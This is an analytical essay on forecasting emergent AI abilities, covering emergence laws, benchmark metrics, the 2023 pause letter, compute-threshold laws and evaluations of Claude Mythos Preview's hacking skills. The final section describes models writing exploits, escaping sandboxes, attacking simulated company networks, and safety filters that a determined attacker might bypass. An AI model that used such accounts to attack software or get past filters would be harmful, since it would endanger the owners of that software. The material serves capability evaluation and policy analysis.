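Warning about the next model requires forecasting how abilities change with scale. This is hardest when every existing model does no better than chance, because extrapolating from flat scores predicts no improvement. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by finetuning weak models, which means giving them extra training on the task itself. The finetuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning at an earlier stage of development, and more finetuning examples moved that point earlier still.

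Snell and colleagues described a model's score on a task as a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

Here *B* is the score before the ability appears, *A* is how steeply the score rises afterwards, and *E* is the loss at which the rise begins. The "emergence law" gives *E* in terms of the number of finetuning examples, *D*:

*E* = *k*(log *D*)ᵅ + *C*

They estimated *k*, *α* and *C* from the finetuned models. They then set *D* to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt and calculated the loss at which a model without finetuning should start to succeed.

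They fitted the law to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then withheld the more advanced of the small models to see how far ahead the law could predict.

| Benchmark | Computation needed for the ability, relative to the models used to predict it |
|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times |
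| Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

How much warning these forecasts give depends on how quickly developers scale up. If a company doubles its computation every six months, a factor of 4.3 gives about a year's notice and a factor of 1.9 gives less than six months'. If its next model uses ten times as much computation as the last, even the best of these forecasts doesn't reach far enough ahead to cover it. Snell and colleagues noted that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities across a factor of 1,000, but the smaller models there could already do the tasks to some extent.

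The test of the emergence law was also partly retrospective, because the larger models already existed and Snell and colleagues compared possible formulas on the same four benchmarks. They made one forecast about a model that did not exist, using a difficult programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems. The law predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion parameters.

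Using this method on a dangerous ability would require examples of that ability for the finetuning. Some dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, also combine many skills. Snell and colleagues warned that finetuning may be less informative about tasks of this kind, which include the work of AI agents.

Other researchers have tried to measure success rates that ordinary tests record as zero. PassUntil, one of the methods that Berti and colleagues list, has a model attempt the same question repeatedly until it succeeds. Researchers can then measure a success rate of one in 10,000 and extrapolate from it.

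### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many jumps were mirages. With Schoelkopf and other colleagues, they then examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They followed each step of the calculation that turns the probability a model assigns to the right answer into its final score, and checked how closely the result still tracked the computation used in training.

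On a test of school science, the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was compared with those of the other listed options, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation that high. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

The probabilities a model gives to the wrong options make its score hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it gives all 0.6 to one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore has to know how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the right one. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out these fluctuations.

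The Brier score did not solve the problem, although it had smoothed out some of the jumps in the 2023 paper. This failure is in tension with Schaeffer's earlier view that people should see artificial general intelligence coming, at least if they rely on such benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but did not know whether anyone could do this accurately enough.

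### The same model, trained again

Chance adds another difficulty. Rosie Zhao's team found that small models identical except for their random seed could either learn a task or fail (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The seed is a number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. In one experiment the team trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size of model.

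Models with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, even when the team made them wider. As depth increased, successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, but most runs succeeded only in much deeper models. There was therefore a real threshold at which the ability became possible, but someone who trained one model of each size would probably notice the ability only in a larger model. Depending on the seed, such a series could show either a sudden jump or steady improvement.

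Rare early successes could serve as a warning. If 3% of training runs succeed at a certain model size, a developer who trains one model will almost certainly see a failure, but one who trains 200 will see about six successes and know that the ability is within reach.

Training 200 copies of its largest model would be too expensive for any company, so Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of existing language models and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the retrained copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored close to zero, and the other reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large consistently scored around or above 25%. The smaller model's two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required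 format, which is a modest ability.

Chance may matter less in ordinary training. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of language models trained with different random seeds, in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially. A forecast based on one run may therefore usually be right but occasionally fail badly.

### Forecasts by people

People also predict AI progress without looking inside any model, and their predictions can be checked later. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Its follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Experts had given a 25% chance of AI progressing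 as much as it did on the MMLU benchmark, and superforecasters about 7%. Experts had given an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems did in July of that year.

This progress was sudden in the sense of being unpredicted. But the results do not vindicate people who fear human extinction, because the institute found no clear relationship between how accurately participants predicted the near future and how likely they thought extinction was.

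Two developments in 2026 were sudden in the sense of being fast. The first was on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of game-like environments whose rules players must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March, in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored below 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

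These scores cannot show whether the ability jumped suddenly as models grew, because the models differ in much more than size. The scores also depend on how people run the test. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Someone who saw only the first result would have underestimated the model.

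The second was in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results by AI. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the rate of the best previous year, when four were resolved. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not simply good at finding counterexamples.

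This count does not show a discontinuity in scale either. The metric is thresholded, because an almost complete proof counts for nothing, so a steadily improving ability could produce a burst of solutions when it reaches the difficulty of many problems at once. Most people probably also failed to predict the burst. Olympiad problems have known solutions and are meant to take a few hours. Forecasters who doubted that AI would master them by 2025 are unlikely to have expected it to settle dozens of famous open problems a year later.

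## The 2023 pause letter and the laws that followed

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It described the competition between laboratories as a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

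The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. It wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm, ways of marking machine-made content, and tracking of large pools of computing power.

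A week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also named Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and engineers at DeepMind. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatories, but no major developer paused.

The letter offered little evidence about emergence. It cited a dozen books and papers on the risks and effects of AI in general, and two papers on GPT-4 to show that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. It did not define "emergent capabilities" or cite the 2022 Google paper that had listed emergent abilities. It complained that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the new systems. That complaint concerns unpredicted change, and would hold even if every test score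 had risen smoothly. Computing nevertheless reported that the letter warned of risks "caused by emergent behaviours", and within two months Stanford HAI presented the mirage paper partly as an answer to the letter.

A second warning, on 30 May, was a single sentence. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). It contained no policy proposal and no account of how extinction might happen, so people with quite different fears could sign it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Meta's leaders did not sign.

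### Hype and distraction

The pause letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper critical of large language models. Its listed authors, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, calling the letter "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do, which leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame machines for what companies have done. They also argued that imagined catastrophes distract from present harms, such as worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few firms.

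The two sides' proposals overlapped more than their language suggests. Gebru and colleagues supported marking machine-made content and holding developers responsible for what their systems produce, both of which were in the letter. They went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the present harms, since its signatories asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth".

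Margaret Mitchell, one of the four (not the Santa Fe researcher Melanie Mitchell), made a more practical objection, which raised a question lawmakers would soon have to answer. She said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The distraction argument spread quickly. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to an editorial in *Nature*, quotes the journal's advice to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether such talk makes people care less about present harms.

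One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table shows the difference between the group that read the existential headlines and the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

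| What people rated | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these results points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed significance after adjustment. It did not recur in the third and largest study, where people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

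The experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because they did not measure how lawmakers or funders divide their time. A person can worry about two things at once, but a hearing day that a legislative committee uses for extinction is not available for bias.

### How remote is the danger?

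Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, discussed the letter online in April 2023. They accepted that AI could do harm but thought a machine capable of escaping human control was at least decades away. LeCun compared making such machines safe to designing seat belts before anyone had built a car. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while no company yet had a car that could drive itself everywhere. Ng said that if human-level AI was 50 years off, a six-month pause at the start would hardly help.

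AI has since settled dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics, so "decades" now looks too long for at least some kinds of intellectual work. LeCun also saw no reason why machines would want to dominate people, since engineers choose their objectives, and the mathematical results do not bear on that argument.

When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun said that developers should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm. Engineers made cars and aircraft safer in roughly this way, which works when problems first appear on a small scale. The Millennium Bridge gave little visible sign of trouble until the crowd reached a critical size, and people who worry about emergent abilities fear that trials of current models will reveal equally little about future ones. LeCun's proposal therefore assumes that small trials would reveal the harm, which is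 the point in dispute.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why some experts are worried and others are not. Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. They tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people might not be able to control. The table shows how many agreed with five of the questionnaire's statements, and the average answer to each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

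| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
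| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

(The survey defined human-level AI as a system better at scientific research than the best human scientists.)

Safety researchers differed from the other professions far more on whether people could switch off a badly behaved system, and on whether the matter was urgent, than on emergence. They were only slightly more inclined to expect unplanned drives to appear. However, the sample contained only about ten safety researchers, most from one fellowship programme.

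The last row also complicates the charge of alarmism. If 77% of the experts think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% think the risk is overstated, at least a fifth must think both.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

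Field also had participants read one of four short texts, including Bill Joy's essay from 2000, and then answer again. None of the texts clearly changed people's minds. Only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

### Who gains from the alarm?

Other critics questioned the companies' motives. Ng told an Australian newspaper that many large companies "would find it convenient" not to have to compete with models that anyone can download, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears...* TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* quotes him as saying in the same interview that such companies are "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". LeCun named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and accused them of attempting "regulatory capture",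 according to Futurism.

If complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million would spend all of it. A large developer might therefore welcome rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. That is a good defense of himself, but it doesn't apply to executives who stayed in the industry. The accusers had interests too. LeCun and Nick Clegg both worked for Meta, which had released its Llama 2 model openly that July and would have suffered from limits on open release. Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, compared fears about AI to past "moral panics" over video games, radio and the bicycle.

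Early in 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked policy experts about regulatory capture in 17 interviews. They defined it as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest, including both rules that are too weak and rules that shut out competitors. Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none at all, and most did not think companies had captured American AI policy. One described industry attempts to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Companies that wanted heavy regulation to crush small rivals might not be expected to do this, although a higher threshold would also have suited a large developer whose own models fell below it.

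The charge has become more plausible since then. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the people with the most money and computing power were "the ones lobbying hardest for regulation", and that start-ups would find a complex certification process much harder than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would. But a rule that suits a large company can still be necessary. The companies' interests are a reason to check their evidence, and anyone who has done so doesn't need to guess at their motives.

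### A line drawn in computation

Governments answered Margaret Mitchell's question about what counts as "more powerful" by setting thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that speed, reaching 10²⁵ operations in ten weeks would take about 5,300 chips, and reaching 10²⁶ would take about 53,000. They estimate that renting newer chips for these runs would cost about $7 million and $70 million, respectively.

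President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make it behave dangerously. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

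A compute threshold is useful to anyone worried about surprises because developers can estimate how much computation a model will take before training starts, while testers can find its abilities only once it exists. A cloud provider can also check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. And because computation is expensive, most small developers fall below the threshold.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures risk only indirectly. It relies on the assumptions that more compute means lower loss, that lower loss means greater ability, and that greater ability means greater risk. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these links is perfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected the four quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. They therefore recommend using the threshold first, to decide which models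 regulators should look at, and then using tests of those models to decide what developers must do.

### California's veto and the state laws

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required more than reporting. Its threshold was a training cost of $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control, and the attorney general could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

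Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using a model's size to decide whether the law applied. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give people "a false sense of security". He added that the bill would impose strict standards even on a large model doing something trivial, without considering whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

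In his 2024 message vetoing California's SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He did not call the bill's supporters alarmists, and he did not mention emergent abilities or the dispute over metrics. He came closest when he complained that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

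Three states have since passed narrower laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes New York's law and compares it with California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315.

| Law | Main duties for large developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
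| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold, along with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from the revoked federal order. Congress has passed no equivalent, though members proposed several bills in 2026.

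These laws mostly require developers to explain their precautions and report what goes wrong. Incident reports, due within three or fifteen days depending on the law, come only after a dangerous ability has appeared. Any earlier warning would have to come from the tests that developers commit to in their frameworks and, in Illinois, from auditors who check whether developers ran them.

### Thresholds and the dispute over metrics

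The metric critique, which holds that some jumps in ability appear only because of how researchers score the answers, does little to weaken the case for thresholds based on scale. Heim and Koessler had allowed for it, writing of "jumps in capabilities, or at least apparent jumps". If ability improves smoothly with compute, compute is a better guide to ability than it would be if abilities arrived unpredictably. No particular number would separate safe models from dangerous ones, but a threshold can work as a filter without one. EU law, for example, classes an online platform as "very large" at 45 million monthly users, although a platform just below that number is much the same.

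If abilities jump as models grow, the case for examining every very large model is stronger. The threshold then has to lie below the point where the jump occurs, which nobody knows. This supports a low threshold with light duties, such as notification and testing, but it is a poor argument for imposing heavy restrictions as soon as a model crosses the threshold.

A more serious problem is that the ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute keeps changing. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An improvement equivalent to a fivefold increase would make a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU's threshold, perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. Counting the extra operations, as the AI Act's preamble suggests,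 hardly helps, because fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as many operations as the main run.

Developers can also let a finished model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way. Neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one counts the computation a model uses after training. Developers can also get under a threshold by training a small model to imitate a large one.

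For such reasons, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had overlooked that regulators use thresholds as a first filter, to select models for closer examination. That is a fair defence for the models the filter catches, but a dangerous model below the threshold would not be examined further.

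Compute thresholds will cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶ operations. Regulators could raise the thresholds to keep their work manageable, but more efficient training is a reason to lower them.

California also added a revenue test, which is easy to check and keeps the number of regulated companies manageable. But the test exempts a company with little revenue from the strictest duties, even if its model is efficient and dangerous and however much computation it used. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not cover small models, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not cover them either.

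## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was unusually good at attacking software. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a limited group of businesses and open-source developers so that they could repair important programs before attackers had similar tools. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic published counts of successful attacks.

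Attacking software requires finding a flaw, called a vulnerability, and then writing a program that takes advantage of it, called an exploit. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both skills. The evidence for a leap is much stronger in exploiting flaws than in finding them, and people who argued about the model were often talking about different skills.

### Abilities that "emerged"

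Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is emergence in the loose sense of an ability that nobody aimed for. Outsiders cannot check the claim without seeing how Anthropic trained the model, but it is plausible because writing an exploit mostly takes skills that AI companies do train, such as reading code and persisting with a long task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

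Anthropic's results do not show emergence in the 2022 sense, because Carlini and colleagues mostly compared Mythos Preview with one earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The two models may have differed in data and training as well as size.

Carlini and colleagues described the change both as a "substantial leap" and as part of a trend. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. But Carlini and colleagues also wrote that "the trajectory is clear", because models could exploit only fairly simple flaws a few months before, and had found no significant ones a few months before that.

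Much of the evidence was hard to verify in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not safely publish them. It published digital fingerprints of some of its reports so that it could later prove it had them at the time. Contractors also checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. This is good evidence that most of the flaws were real, but it does not show whether an older model could have found them.

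### The same jump on different tests

Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox web browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised program can do.

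As on an exact-match test, an attempt that almost works gets no credit here, so a moderate gain in skill could produce a huge rise in the score. Suppose each model made 400 attempts and an exploit takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. Raising the success rate on each step from 59% to 92% would then increase the number of exploits from 2 to 181.

Anthropic also used a test that gave partial credit, on which Mythos Preview's gain was moderate for less severe crashes and abrupt for the most severe. Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash they caused at each from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model each reached grade 1 in 150 to 175 cases, grade 2 in about 100, and grade 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of grades 1 and 2, two to four times as many, depending on whether the earlier models' counts for those grades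 overlap. It also reached grade 5, complete control of the program's actions, ten times.

In May two university-led teams published harder tests. David Brumley, who built one with Seunghyun Lee, wrote in a post for the security company Bugcrowd that some articles called Mythos the end of human work on application security and others called it over-hyped, so he decided to gather data. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, with V8's own sandbox left on. Software checked how many of 16 steps towards full control a model had completed, without relying on anyone's judgement. Each model had three runs of 300 turns on each flaw, and the table counts the best result.

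| Furthest stage (number of flaws out of 41) | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Full success: ran code of its own choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

(Each row includes the flaws on which a model got further.)

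Lee and Brumley also ran a second set of tests in which the software prompted models to keep going or to wrap up. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combined both sets and counted full success on 21 of the 41 flaws for Mythos Preview and on none for any other model. GPT-5.5 fully succeeded on one or two flaws, depending on the count, but only in OpenAI's own Codex software.

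Partial credit makes the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 much smaller. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives average scores out of 16. Mythos Preview scored 9.55 without prompting, compared with 4.30 for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The best scores for the two models were 9.90 and 5.51. By this measure, Mythos Preview was about twice as good.

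The rest of the gap built up across the stages. Mythos Preview triggered 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5. When it triggered one, it gained control inside the sandbox about twice as often, and from there it got outside about four times as often. These ratios multiply to a roughly tenfold difference, with Mythos Preview escaping the sandbox on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 2. The all-or-nothing score therefore exaggerates how much skill the model had gained, but the gain was also uneven. It was largest at escaping the sandbox, which is the stage that matters to a browser's owner. All eight publicly available models mostly stalled at or before the sandbox, while Mythos Preview got past it on half the flaws.

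Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran the other, much larger test, *ExploitGym*. They collected 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, and gave each model two hours per flaw with standard defences switched off. They then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks each model had solved.

| Model | Exploits, defences off | Exploits, defences on |
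|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compared Mythos Preview's 157 exploits with Opus 4.6's 15, a tenfold increase. But the increase was less than threefold over OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was already available for testing by April. GPT-5.5, publicly available by mid-May, came within a quarter of Mythos Preview's total and did better on Linux, with 22 exploits to 12. The increase looks like a single jump among Anthropic's models, but more like a series of large steps when every company's models are included. With the defences on, it again looks partly like a single jump.

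A shorter time limit would have made the models look more alike. In a longer experiment, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. A low score also doesn't always mean a lack of ability. Opus 4.7 was newer than Opus 4.6 but scored lower because it often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped. Anthropic helped run the trials of Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues wrote that all the models had identical prompts.

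Progress looked smoothest in tests on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Anthropic tested its models on 12 contracts that thieves had exploited in 2026, after the models' training data ended, and added up how much each model could steal in a simulation. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The amount had doubled every 1.1 months across successive models until late 2025, then every 0.7 months. At the faster rate, a 75% increase takes less than three weeks.

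On this test, Mythos Preview appears to continue a trend that had already steepened. But the test has weaknesses. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, so it had little room to score higher. Its lead came largely from being the only model to do so, and a single contract that holds a lot of money can change the total considerably.

### The British tests and the comparison with GPT-5.5

AISI tested Mythos Preview the same month and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

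AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished the whole attack on the network in 3 of 10 attempts, while Opus 4.6, the next-best model, never finished it. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16, an improvement of a little over a third. The difference in complete attacks is less certain than it looks because there were so few attempts. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, all three successes would still have gone to Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten.

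The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Soon afterwards GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the attack. The Decoder rated it on a par with Mythos Preview, and dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Sceptics saw this as a strong argument that Anthropic had exaggerated, because OpenAI had released an equally capable model and no catastrophe had followed.

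In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found two problems with the claim that Mythos Preview was only equal to GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved before the model was finished, which was in fact close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the tests were also saturated, meaning that both models scored near the maximum, so the tests could not show whether one was better.

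AISI's results changed when it received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The checkpoint also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. People who called the models equal in April had a reasonable basis, but they were describing a version that Anthropic's partners were not using.

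The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence, because the publicly available GPT-5.5 mostly would not do what the tests measured. Wang and colleagues had tested the model without its usual safeguards. When they switched OpenAI's safety filters back on and used ordinary prompts, the filters stopped the model before it took any action in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. A determined attacker might still have found a way round the filters.

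### Ahead of the trend

AISI also tracks the longest hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

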